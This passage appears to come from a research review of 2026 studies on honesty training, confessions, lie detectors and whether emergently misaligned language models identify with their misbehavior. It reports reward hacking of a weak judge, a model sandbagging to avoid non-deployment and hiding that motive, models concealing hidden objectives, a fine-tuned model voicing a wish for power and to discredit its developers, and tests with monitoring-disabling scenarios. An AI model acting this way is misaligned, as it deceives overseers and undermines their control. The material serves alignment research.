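They kept the questions on which the model's belief in the correct answer was between 0.4 and 0.8, so that it would have given both right and wrong answers. The wrong answers in the self-generated set were ones the model had given, while those in the foreign set were options it had never chosen. Both sets used the same questions, dialogue format and wording. A multiple-choice version had 1,188 dialogues on 594 questions in each set, and a free-answer version had 976 dialogues on 488 questions. Another set contained all ten samples for each question, both right and wrong.

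"Never" here means only "not in ten samples." An answer that GPT-4.1 gives 10% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of not appearing in ten samples, so the foreign set may include some of the model's occasional mistakes. That would make the two sets more alike, so it can't explain why their effects were so different.

In one test, the experimenters put a right or wrong answer in the model's turn, under a system prompt that told it to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake. They then asked whether the answer was truthful, and calculated

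discrimination = P(admits an error | wrong answer) − P(admits an error | right answer).

A model that always gives the same reply scores 0. The table gives discrimination in percentage points, along with results from two other tests.

| Test | Untrained GPT-4.1 | Trained on its own mistakes | Trained on foreign mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination under orders to conceal | About 5 | 5 | 48 |
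| Errors on questions GPT-4.1 had answered correctly | "Essentially 0%" or 9% | 11% | 48% |
| Rejects a wrong answer of its own | Not classifiable | 47% | 27% |
| Rejects a foreign wrong answer | Not classifiable | 89% | 89% |

The discrimination scores come from 100 questions. A gap of 43 points is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions, but two training runs on the same data could also differ, and the experiment gives little idea of how much.

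When the system prompt only told the models to defend their answers, the untrained GPT-4.1 no longer admitted errors reliably, but both trained copies still did. The two copies differed only under the stronger order to conceal them.

The difference was larger on two of the hidden-objective tasks from *Spilling the Beans*. The copy trained on foreign mistakes scored near the maximum when asked directly, while the others scored much lower. It was also the only copy that reliably revealed the objective when asked open-ended questions. Using all ten samples per question gave roughly four to five times as many dialogues but did not close the gap, so a shortage of self-generated examples probably doesn't explain it.

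To measure how much the training reduced accuracy, Chaurasia and colleagues gave the free-answer copies factual questions that GPT-4.1 had previously answered correctly. They report the untrained model's error rate as essentially 0% in their introduction and 9% in their results. The 0% may just reflect how they chose the questions, and the 9% is plausible if they asked that model again and some answers changed. Depending on the baseline, training on the model's own mistakes added 2 to 11 percentage points of error, and training on foreign mistakes added 39 to 48. A copy trained with the original recipe from *Spilling the Beans* was wrong 43% of the time.

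This difference is roughly as expected, given how surprising the answers were to the model. GPT-4.1 already got the selected MMLU-Pro questions wrong 20 to 60% of the time, so it has to change little to fit a training set in which about half the answers are its own mistakes. The probability of a mistake from another source has to rise from near zero to about one half.

### Belief and reflex

Chaurasia and colleagues first suspected that GPT-4.1 believes its own mistakes. If it thinks an answer is right, then training it to call the answer false may correct a fact without teaching it to admit mistakes. They built two more self-generated sets, matched on question difficulty. GPT-4.1's average belief in the wrong answers was 0.13 in one set and 0.65 in the other. If their suspicion were right, the copy trained to confess to the weakly held mistakes should have been more honest elsewhere. But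 the copies trained on the two sets were about equally good at admitting hidden objectives, and both were far worse at it than the copy trained on foreign mistakes.

This is weaker evidence against the role of belief than it seems. If a model answers a question correctly at least 40% of the time, no wrong answer to it can have a belief above 0.6. The questions in the main comparison therefore can't average 0.65, so these sets must have used harder questions or a different measure of belief. On a hard question, a belief of 0.13 may only mean the model was guessing among several options. It hasn't learned that such a guess is wrong, though it may well have learned that about an option it never picks. The difference between a little belief and none could then matter much more than the difference between 0.65 and 0.13.

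Li and colleagues found that the model's beliefs matter. They collected questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least seven times. They trained one copy to call that answer false, which is correct, and most of the transfer to hidden objectives disappeared. Much of the transfer returned when they trained another copy to call it true and the right answer false. Apparently an admission teaches general honesty only if it agrees with what the model believes, even when the belief is mistaken.

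The model trained on its own mistakes rejected 89% of another's wrong answers, the same rate as the copy trained on another's mistakes. This counts against a further possible explanation, that its training had taught it to reject only its own answers. The model also rejected its own wrong answers more often than the copy did, yet it was less honest elsewhere.

Chaurasia and colleagues tentatively conclude that what transfers is a habit of giving reports that match the model's beliefs. This fits the experiment on very hard questions well, but fits their own comparison of weak and strong beliefs less well, unless the weakly held answers were mostly guesses.

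### Whose mistake it is

Both copies rejected others' mistakes much more readily than their own. This doesn't establish a sense of ownership, because the question was whether the answer was correct, and a model will tend to defend an answer it judges correct, whoever gave it. The experimenters did not ask the copies whether they had written the answers or whether such mistakes were typical of them.

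A mistake counted as the model's own if the model would choose it, regardless of who wrote it. In the multiple-choice version, all the wrong answers came from the benchmark's options and the wording around them was the same, so the model could not tell its own mistakes from another's by style. In *Spilling the Beans*, GPT-4.1 apparently wrote the wrong answers itself, on request, but it would seldom have given them when trying to answer the question.

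Li and colleagues call the mistakes in their method on-policy, because the model learns to make them. Chaurasia and colleagues call the same recipe off-policy, because the model did not make those mistakes before training. Both terms are accurate, but "on-policy" describes the mistakes after training and "off-policy" describes them before it.

Learning to make the mistakes seems essential. When Li and colleagues trained only the second turn, GPT-4.1 practiced admitting to mistakes it had not learned to make. It then admitted to hidden objectives much less often on two of the tasks and revealed no details on any of them. During training, adding an instruction to answer falsely restored part of the effect.

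This is probably because the untrained model already judged such answers with 99% accuracy, so training on the second turn could teach it almost nothing. Training on false answers without admissions lowered that accuracy to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Training on both false answers and admissions therefore had some dishonesty to correct. Foreign mistakes may have an advantage because they teach the model to tell falsehoods that it recognizes as false and then admit them.

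The advantage of training on foreign mistakes may also come partly from disobedience. Training GPT-4.1 to give false answers reduced how often it followed a system prompt over a conflicting user request from 72% to 61%. In every test where training on foreign mistakes did better, a system prompt ordered the model to hide something, so a less obedient model would look more honest. Li and colleagues think disobedience contributes to their results but is probably not the main cause. Measuring obedience in the copies trained on their own mistakes and in those trained on foreign ones would show how much of the difference it explains.

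How training presents an admission also matters. When a system prompt told the model to admit factual errors throughout training, it later revealed no details on two of the four hidden-objective tasks, which resembles the effect of an inoculation prompt. When the prompt instead described an assistant that values honesty above all else, the model revealed more details, but on only two of the tasks. This gives some support to the idea that training changes the model's picture of the Assistant's character.

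All results on own and foreign mistakes come from GPT-4.1, whose weights outside researchers cannot access, and most come from a single random seed. The mistakes were honest errors on exam questions, which may have little in common with malicious advice or cheating. The model's belief in a foreign mistake is also near zero by definition, so, as Chaurasia and colleagues acknowledge, their data cannot fully separate the effect of a mistake's source from the effect of the model's disbelief.

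Dubiński and colleagues collected obvious lies from GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, which could be used to test whether authorship or disbelief explains the gap. GPT-4.1 presumably believes neither set, so adding a truthful second turn to both would vary the author while keeping belief near zero. If the copies trained on each set were equally honest, disbelief would be the better explanation.

### Confessing to misconduct

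*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models to confess to misconduct in their own responses. A model answers a request and receives a reward for the answer. It then writes a separate confession, listing what a good answer should have done and whether its answer did so, and receives a second reward based only on the confession's honesty. The model keeps the first reward even if it admits to cheating.

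They expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn the second reward. If an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a cheat has a 50% chance, training favors cheating. But if a dishonest confession would also succeed half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, because the model can point to how it cheated.

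In one experiment, a model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required number in parentheses after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. The judge became worse at spotting failures, but the accuracy of the model's confessions rose to nearly 100%, even though the same weak judge scored them.

A model can therefore learn to admit faults in text it wrote, at least of this kind. The results on the exam questions may differ because of whether the model knows it did something wrong. Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose, and most of GPT-4.1's exam mistakes presumably came from confusion. But the methods and tests differ so much that the comparison is only suggestive.

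Confessions can also be incomplete. In another test, the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After confession training, it often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay under the limit. For a misaligned model, this motive is arguably more important to know than the errors.

A model confessing about its own response can use the activations it computed while writing it. Barak and colleagues ask whether this makes a model's confessions more accurate for its own transcripts than for another model's, but leave the question for later work. Li and colleagues provide a hint in *Spilling the Beans*. Their self-report model was slightly worse at admitting hidden objectives, and revealed fewer details, when given transcripts produced by the original GPT-4.1 instead of its own. It still did far better than the untrained model,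 so it was often confessing in the first person to what another model had done.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on a model's own lies would help it recognize lies in general. They asked open models a question neutrally, then again under pressure, such as a threat to shut down a chess-playing model if it played too well. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on the models' own responses to answer "did you lie?" and measured the probability that a lie received a higher score than a truthful answer. This probability rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than prompting a model without this fine-tuning.

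This poor transfer matches the results with GPT-4.1, where the honesty learned from training on its own mistakes did not generalize far. It does not fit easily with an explanation based on what the model knows, because these models had contradicted answers they gave when asked neutrally. However, it is hard to tell how many of the responses were deliberate lies. A check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels, and Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes have no access to the reason for its answer. The poor transfer is also weak evidence about the effect of source, because there was no matched detector trained on lies that were not the model's own.

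Models detected lies better when asked about the AI in a transcript than when asked about themselves. Some of this difference may be due to format, since the simplest self-report question required a one-letter answer and the third-person question allowed an explanation. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when asked about itself. If so, its denial would reflect the role more than its ability to detect lies.

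*Ablating Split Personality Training* examines another method, in which an "honest persona" separate from the Assistant reviews the model's response and flags misbehavior. The persona is a LoRA adapter, and training it on a clean model worked as well as training it on a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its scoring and hide that it did so. Because the persona could report a fault without having been trained on the model that had it, its reports are weak evidence that the Assistant regards the fault as its own.

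## Whether misaligned models identify with their misbehavior

A model might admit that an answer was false and still regard such answers as out of character. Identification, the tendency to treat a behavior as typical of oneself, must therefore be tested separately. Weckauff and colleagues ran the most direct tests, on six fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, and the results depended heavily on the training data. The copy trained on bad medical advice nearly always said it resembled a misaligned system, as did two others. The remaining three also gave harmful answers, but they said every time that they resembled the aligned system.

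### Six models and two patterns

The six copies differed only in their training dataset; each was trained with rank-32 adapters for a single pass over the data. Weckauff and colleagues tested each copy's behavior with 350 questions covering stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics. GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and answers scoring above 3 counted as harmful. They ran this test once with a single answer per question and once with the worst of ten.

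The table shows the worst-of-ten results next to the two tests of identification introduced earlier, the choice between two described AI systems and the choice between the model's own answer and an alternative. A range in a cell covers all three advice models in that group.

| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description | Claimed its own high-harm answers |
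|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 99% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 93% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 88% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 14% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% | Mostly disowned them |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% | Mostly disowned them |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first three "coherent-persona" models, because what they say about themselves fits what they do, and the last three "inverted-persona" models. The inversion is only partial. The inverted models never picked the misaligned description, but when they rated themselves directly on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), they scored 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen.

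The worst-of-ten measure makes the inversion look starker than it may be. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with the same probability p every time. The chance of at least one harmful answer in ten tries is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which reaches 65% when p is only 0.10, and 97% when p is 0.30. If p varies between questions, its average has to be higher than this to give the same totals, so these are minimums. The insecure-code model could therefore have answered harmlessly most of the time, in which case it did resemble the aligned system more closely, and its choice was correct. This excuse works less well for the security and legal models, which Weckauff and colleagues count among the most misaligned of the six.

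The insecure-code model claimed 97% of its harmless answers and 14% of its harmful ones. Each answer was paired with an alternative of the opposite kind, so the model chose the harmful option 3% of the time when it had written the harmless one. Only the 11-point difference between 14% and 3% can reflect recognition of its own text. The original Qwen wrote the alternatives, with instructions to match the length and style. So when the insecure-code model disowned a harmful answer, it claimed a harmless one that the model had produced before fine-tuning.

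Weckauff and colleagues repeated these tests on Llama 3.1 70B and found the same two groups, though they were less sharply separated. The "Difference" column below is the rate in the second column minus the rate in the third. This distinguishes recognition of the model's own text from a general preference for harmful or harmless answers.

| Training data (Llama 3.1 70B) | Chose the harmful answer when it was its own | Chose the harmful answer when it was not | Difference | Chose the misaligned description |
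|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 90% | 41% | 49 points | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 81% | 41% | 40 points | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 67% | 43% | 24 points | 76% |
| Insecure code | 25% | 12% | 13 points | 1% |
| Security advice | 30% | 29% | 1 point | 10% |
| Legal advice | 41% | 35% | 6 points | 14% |

The first three differences are unreliable because the Llama models trained on those datasets had only six to eight harmless answers to test. The security and legal models had a mild preference for calling harmless answers their own, and it made almost no difference whether they had written them.

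In a further test, the Qwen models predicted the score a judge would give their answer, either before writing it or after seeing it. All six overestimated the harm in harmless answers and underestimated it in harmful ones. This pattern is nearly inevitable on a five-point scale, because a wrong prediction for a 1 must be too high and a wrong prediction for a 5 must be too low. The two groups did not differ noticeably, which is still informative because they differ completely when choosing between descriptions.

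### The split and the source of the data

The share of runs in which a model identified with the misaligned system ranged from zero to nearly all, although Qwen probably generated none of the six datasets. If so, the split cannot come from a difference between self-generated and foreign data. Comparing a model trained on its own bad financial advice with one trained on another source's insecure code could therefore show a very large gap in identification unrelated to authorship. A fair test would have to hold the content fixed, for example by having Qwen write its own bad answers to the same financial questions, with the same errors.

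It is harder to rule out an effect of source in a broader sense, meaning the paper each dataset came from. The financial, sports and medical datasets come from a paper by Turner and others, the insecure code from one by Betley and others, and the legal and security advice from one by Chua and others. The split between coherent and inverted models therefore coincides exactly with the split between Turner's datasets and the rest. Anything Turner's three datasets share, such as the prompts used to generate bad advice or how blatant that advice is, could explain the result as well as their subject matter does. Weckauff and colleagues say they do not know which property of the data is responsible.

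Format is an obvious possible explanation, since code differs from advice in many ways. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues compared the directions in activation space that separate misaligned from aligned answers in different fine-tuned models. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from the medical and financial models, and −0.04 between those from the medical and insecure-code models. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

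But models trained on legal and security advice still called themselves aligned. Weckauff and colleagues also found that the medical model's direction for harmful behavior was about as similar to the legal and security models' directions (0.70 to 0.72) as the three coherent models' directions were to one another (0.65 to 0.81). So two models can apparently produce harm in much the same way internally but describe themselves in opposite ways.

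The models may also misbehave in different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and scored each on eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They expressed each change as a share of how much worse the behavior could have become. When two fine-tuned models had identical scores on the usual eight-question misalignment test, the median gap on the behavior where they differed most was 0.28, four times what resampling the questions would produce. They also cite an earlier observation that training on insecure code tends to produce control-seeking and invasions of privacy, while training on incorrect advice produces directly harmful recommendations.

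Claude Sonnet 4.6 based the descriptions that models chose between on the kinds of harm seen in the 350 questions, such as reinforcing stereotypes. A model whose misbehavior takes another form could accurately reject such a description. A better test would describe the tested model's particular misbehavior.

An experiment on source could also miss an effect where the rate is near 0% or 100%. With foreign financial advice, Qwen already chose the misaligned description in almost every run, so self-generated advice could not raise the rate, and with insecure code the rate could not fall. The rates for the Llama models trained on medical or legal advice, 76% and 14%, could move in either direction, as could the direct self-ratings.

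### Separate directions for harm and self-assessment

Weckauff and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the Qwen models. At every eighth layer they averaged the activations over each answer, and then took the difference between the mean for harmful answers and the mean for harmless ones:

d_harm = (mean activation, harmful) − (mean activation, harmless).

Weckauff and colleagues computed d_self in the same way, from answers in which the model rated itself misaligned and answers in which it rated itself aligned. The cosine similarity between the two directions was close to zero in every model. Simple classifiers could predict each property from the activations, but a classifier trained on one property did not reliably predict the other. They conclude that models encode harmful behavior and self-assessment independently, so one could change without the other.

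The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions have a cosine similarity of around 1/√n, or about 0.014 for 5,000 dimensions, so any two unrelated measurements should give nearly orthogonal directions. These measurements also differ in more than the property of interest. The harm direction comes from ordinary answers to questions, while the self-assessment direction comes from labels, numbers and ratings. Because the averages include the answer itself, the self-assessment direction may partly represent which label the model had just written. Classifiers could decode the self-assessment almost perfectly from an early layer onward, which fits that explanation.

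The two directions were also orthogonal in the coherent models. Separate encoding may allow self-description to differ from behavior, but it does not by itself explain why the two matched after training on financial advice but not after training on legal advice.

A sequential training experiment shows more clearly that self-rated misalignment and harmful answers can change separately. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and then on one of the three advice datasets from Turner and others. Compared with training on bad advice alone, this raised the models' self-rated misalignment but barely changed their rate of harmful answers. In the reverse order, both measures fell. Training second on examples in which the assistant denies being conscious reduced harmful answers by a similar amount, so that reduction probably did not depend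 on the content of the claim.

### Answering in character or by introspection

A misaligned model might say it is misaligned for two broad reasons. The persona explanation is that fine-tuning has changed the Assistant, and the model answers as that character would. Marks and colleagues expect such a change because a person who slips security holes into code is more likely than average to want to harm people in other ways. The introspective explanation is that the model's answer depends on information about the model's own dispositions, beyond what it could infer about the character.

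Both explanations fit the coherent models. The persona explanation fits the financial model's results a little better, because that model claimed its own harmless answers only about half the time or less. A villain in a story is consistently villainous, so a model answering as one would tend to disown harmless answers. But a model with a rough sense of its general tendency and no memory of the exceptions would look the same.

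Inverted models count against the claim that models introspect reliably, since the legal and security models misbehaved often and did not report it. They are less of a problem for the persona explanation, but only because it is so flexible. Someone who writes insecure code without a warning is hiding what they are doing, and such a character would naturally claim to be harmless. But if a malicious character may either boast about misbehavior or lie about it, the explanation fits every result in the table, so it needs to specify in advance which character a dataset implies.

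Weckauff and colleagues' data can test one prediction of the lying-character explanation, that a model concealing its misbehavior should understate the harm in its own answers more than an openly malicious model does. The two groups showed no notable difference when predicting their scores, and all six models made the same kind of errors when rating one another's answers. This counts somewhat against deliberate concealment, but the scores cluster too closely around the middle to settle it. Weckauff and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, in which some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behavior without much strengthening those behind self-report.

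Experiments on model internals support some role for personas. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, adding a "toxic persona" feature made models more misaligned, and removing it made them less so. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separately interpretable features. Features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while those related to safety and to being an assistant became weaker. Adjusting single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

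Vetter and colleagues also asked whether human-written text could cause emergent misalignment. They conclude that a relevant topic is not enough, and that the structure of the responses or phrasing typical of models plays an important part. If phrasing affects whether the model's character changes at all, then who wrote the examples could affect self-attribution through phrasing, even when the bad advice is the same.

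None of this work shows that the persona features cause the self-reports. One could test that by strengthening such a feature in an inverted model and checking whether the model begins to choose the misaligned description. One could test for introspection by showing the original Qwen a sample of the training examples and asking how an assistant that wrote them would describe itself. If its predictions matched the six models' self-reports, including those of the inverted models, introspection would not be needed to explain the reports.

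### Whether fine-tuning produces a persona

The persona explanation assumes that a new character is answering. Li and colleagues reject a complete switch of persona because, as described earlier, harm depended on how far a question was from the training examples when models were fine-tuned, but not when they were instructed to be evil. The table gives the rank correlation between distance and harm for models fine-tuned on insecure code, for the original models instructed to be evil, and for the original models given eight examples of evil answers in the prompt.

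| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil instruction | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | +0.43 |

Models differed widely under the two prompting methods, which the averages don't show. With an evil instruction, Olmo showed the same relationship as it did after fine-tuning, and Gemma showed nearly the reverse. The average is close to zero mainly because these opposite results cancel out.

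This comparison used only models fine-tuned on insecure code, and Qwen and Llama models trained on that data did not identify as misaligned. The comparison may therefore have tested the persona explanation on a dataset where that explanation was already weakest. Repeating it with the risky financial advice would be much more informative about models that do describe themselves as malicious.

Marks and colleagues propose that fine-tuning changes the Assistant itself, whereas an instruction to be evil may leave the Assistant intact and have it play a villain. If so, fine-tuned and instructed models should differ, and the finding is evidence against the view that emergent misalignment is role-play more than against the view that fine-tuning changes the Assistant.

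Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to maintain any character. They had models answer 30 moral questions on a scale from 0 to 5 while playing each of 100 characters, and asked every question ten times. They measured stability as the inverse of the average spread across repeated answers. Across four model families, stability fell by 75% after training on insecure code, so answers varied roughly four times as much as before. It fell by 60% after training on secure code, or about two and a half times the original variation, so most of the instability seems to come from fine-tuning on code, whether or not the code is secure.

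The harmful training also had the more distinctive effect of making answers more extreme. GPT-4o chose an end of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. None of the four families lost a statistically detectable amount of accuracy on a general knowledge test. If harmful training makes answers more all-or-nothing, near-unanimous choices such as 0% and 100% may exaggerate how strongly a model leans toward one description of itself. Costa and Vicente studied characters assigned in the prompt, so it is uncertain whether the same happens when a model answers as its default self.

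### Contradictory answers to the same question

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) measured instability in the default character in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They wrote 175 questions, each with one clear reading and either high stakes or an obvious best answer, so that a consistent system would have little reason to vary. Each model answered every question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the answers into groups, separating those that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. They measured spread as entropy over these groups instead of over tokens, so it is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible.

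Sixteen standard chat models averaged 0.06 nats. A copy of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.89, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question, and gave incompatible answers about who it was. Asked whether it had goals its developers did not intend, it said in one answer that it wanted power and meant to discredit its developers, and in another that doing the right thing sometimes requires breaking the rules. Asked how it differed from a standard assistant, it once mentioned generating malware, which is close to the truth, and once said it specialized in romance writing. Most of its answers to that question were vaguer.

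These results change how to interpret an average self-rating. Vaugrante and colleagues' GPT-4.1, also trained on insecure code, rated itself 0.59 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). A model that always rated itself moderately harmful would get that score, and so would one that called itself harmful in 59% of samples and harmless in the rest, but only the first would have a settled view of itself. Reporting the distribution of answers would distinguish the two cases without requiring more data.

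Some of the contradictions may occur because fine-tuning damaged the models' general abilities. The insecure-code model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 94% to 78%. But a version whose training examples included more explicit reasoning scored 93% and was still much less consistent than ordinary GPT-4.1, and several other fine-tuned models became inconsistent without losing any mathematical ability. Mixing harmless data into the training set restored normal consistency in two models trained on politically slanted economics, although Graham and colleagues ran only a few trials.

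Weckauff and colleagues' models chose the same description in nearly every run. This consistency may partly reflect the use of different base models from Graham and colleagues', but the form of the question probably matters too. Graham and colleagues let the model say anything, while Weckauff and colleagues gave it two complete character descriptions and asked only for a letter. A slight but steady preference for one description would be enough to produce near-unanimous answers, at least if the model strongly favors the likelier letter. The test can show which character a model leans toward, but not whether it would produce either one unaided.

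Differences in consistency could confound a comparison of models trained on self-generated and foreign data. Training a model on its own text usually changes it less, so it might also leave the model more consistent. The model's self-reports could then look firmer than those of a copy trained on foreign text, even if it identified with the misbehavior no more strongly.

### Role-play and belief

If a misaligned model were only playing a part, it would probably drop its claims under mild pressure. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by comparing emergently misaligned models with models trained to play historical figures such as Darwin. They placed a false claim in the model's own turn, replied that many experts disagree, and recorded whether the model maintained the claim. They also asked questions whose answers depended on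 the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it. For the historical figures, the claims were errors of the period, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

Their third measure was a truth probe, a classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They scaled its output so that false statements average 0 and true statements average 1, then measured how far training the model moved the scores of the relevant falsehoods toward 1. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows:

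| Training | Defends the false claim | Reasons from it | Shift toward "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical character, 300 example answers | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Historical character, Open Character Training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Bad medical advice | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

Open Character Training is a longer procedure that teaches the model to prefer in-character answers to its ordinary ones, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. After the shorter training, the model was equally recognizable as the character, giving the character's name, era and occupation 98% of the time. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character, so the low figure of 14% does not mean that the role-play had broken down.

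The misaligned model defended 56% of the false claims it had asserted but only 35% of the true ones, while untrained models showed the opposite pattern. A general tendency to stand by its claims therefore does not explain the result. The amount of training does not explain it either, because models trained on a character with the same method and number of examples scored lower on all three measures.

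The 0.28 applies only to claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them. Scores for neutral falsehoods hardly changed. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be detecting how plausible or likely a statement seems to the model, which is not the same as believing it. The claims also differed between the kinds of model, and a claim about the aether may be easier to give up than a moral position. For the historical characters, at least, the probe and the behavior agreed to some extent. The model defended a claim roughly 7% of the time when its probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above.

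Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary character training leads a model to adopt a role it already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's view of the world. This supports the version of the persona explanation in which fine-tuning changes the Assistant, and it helps explain why an evil instruction had such different effects in Li and colleagues' experiments.

The misaligned model also stood by claims it had not written. Sturgeon and colleagues supplied all of them, and in open conversation the model gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time. Evidently, a model can commit itself to a misaligned statement because of its content, without having produced it. Running the same challenge on false claims sampled from the model could show whether it defends its own statements more firmly.

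A commitment of this kind may not show up in a model's self-report. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B on insecure code, claims about historical atrocities again shifted strongly toward "true". When Weckauff and colleagues trained the 32B version on insecure code, its self-report in every run was that it resembled the aligned system. If the two sizes behave alike, a model's internal representation of what is true can change along with its behavior while its description of itself barely changes.

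## How a model's identity ties misbehavior to itself

To attribute a habit to itself, a model needs some idea of what it is. Several experiments from 2026 change that idea, through training or the system prompt, and then measure the model's behavior. They show that the effect of harmful examples can depend a lot on what the model takes itself to be. None of them varies who wrote the examples, so they can't show whether a model attributes bad advice to itself more readily when it wrote the advice than when someone else did.

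### Scattered answers to "Who are you?"

Tagade and colleagues asked each of their fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times and checked whether each answer named the model or its developer. They also converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and grouped answers whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. The original models' answers fell into one or two groups. After harmful fine-tuning, most models gave many different answers, in some cases dozens, and often left out their own name. Tagade and colleagues call this identity fragmentation.

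GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception and still described itself much as before. Its answers varied widely only when the question included an instruction to respond as a Python string, a format that resembles its training data.

The number of groups may exaggerate how much identity a model has lost. One of the training sets consists of unpopular aesthetic preferences, which are harmless in themselves but still cause emergent misalignment. After training on it, GPT-4.1 answered "Who are you?" with lines like "Kazoo orchestras are the passion of my existence". The model had been trained to express odd tastes, and each new taste in its answers can form a new group whether or not it can still identify itself. A multiple-choice question about its developer would help distinguish lost identity from learned tastes. The financial and medical datasets are not about the assistant's tastes,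 so scattered answers after training on those are better evidence of lost identity.

Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment destabilizes the aligned character rather than installing a coherent bad one. This seems to conflict with the finding that the Qwen models trained on financial or medical advice chose the misaligned description almost every time. Both findings could be right, because a model might consistently lean toward bad values even if it no longer gives its name reliably. Costa and Vicente found a possible internal counterpart of the instability in Qwen3-235B. After harmful fine-tuning, the differences between characters assigned in the prompt lay along fewer dimensions of the model's activations than in the original model or a benignly trained control.

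### Training a model to recognize its own text

Harmful fine-tuning also reduced self-recognition to about chance in every combination of model and dataset that Tagade and colleagues tested except one, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B trained on unpopular aesthetics. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code lost the ability even though it still gave its name correctly. The harmful data had nothing to do with authorship, so the researchers asked whether training self-recognition directly would protect alignment.

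The 2,000 training examples have the same format as the test, where the model answers "1" or "2" to pick its own news summary over one by Claude. The controls were equally large sets of correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions and a word-counting task. The misalignment score was the average of four rates, measured on the usual eight open questions, on TruthfulQA (a test built around common misconceptions), and in two scenarios: one where the model could disable its monitoring and one where it could frame a colleague.

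Self-recognition training was not unusually effective at reducing misalignment. In GPT-4.1 trained on unpopular aesthetics, average misalignment fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08 after follow-up training on self-recognition, either kind of correct advice, or general-knowledge questions. The original model scored 0.03. In Qwen 2.5 32B, self-recognition reduced misalignment the least of the four, and correct advice reduced it the most.

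On Qwen, the word-counting control reduced the misalignment caused by unpopular aesthetics and risky financial advice, both of which had made the model worse at counting words. It did not reduce the misalignment caused by bad medical advice, which had made the model better at counting. Tagade and colleagues suggest that a narrow intervention reduces misalignment by restoring an ability that the harmful training damaged. If so, self-recognition could work simply because it was one of the damaged abilities.

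Identity also does not easily explain why self-recognition training improved the misaligned model's behavior. The summaries labeled as the model's own came from the misaligned model, so it was learning to recognize a misaligned model's writing. If recognizing its own text strengthened whatever character a model currently has, this training should have made the misalignment worse. One possible explanation is that the misaligned GPT-4.1's summaries carried little of the bad character, since an earlier write-up of the project says they still read much like the original model's.

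Self-recognition training worked better as prevention, before the harmful fine-tuning. On GPT-4.1, it was the only treatment that lowered all four measures. Both kinds of correct advice increased errors on TruthfulQA, and on Qwen they made the misalignment from risky financial advice worse than it was with no treatment. Self-recognition training did not substantially worsen misalignment in any combination of model and data. It was the most consistent treatment, though correct medical advice worked better on Seed against risky financial advice.

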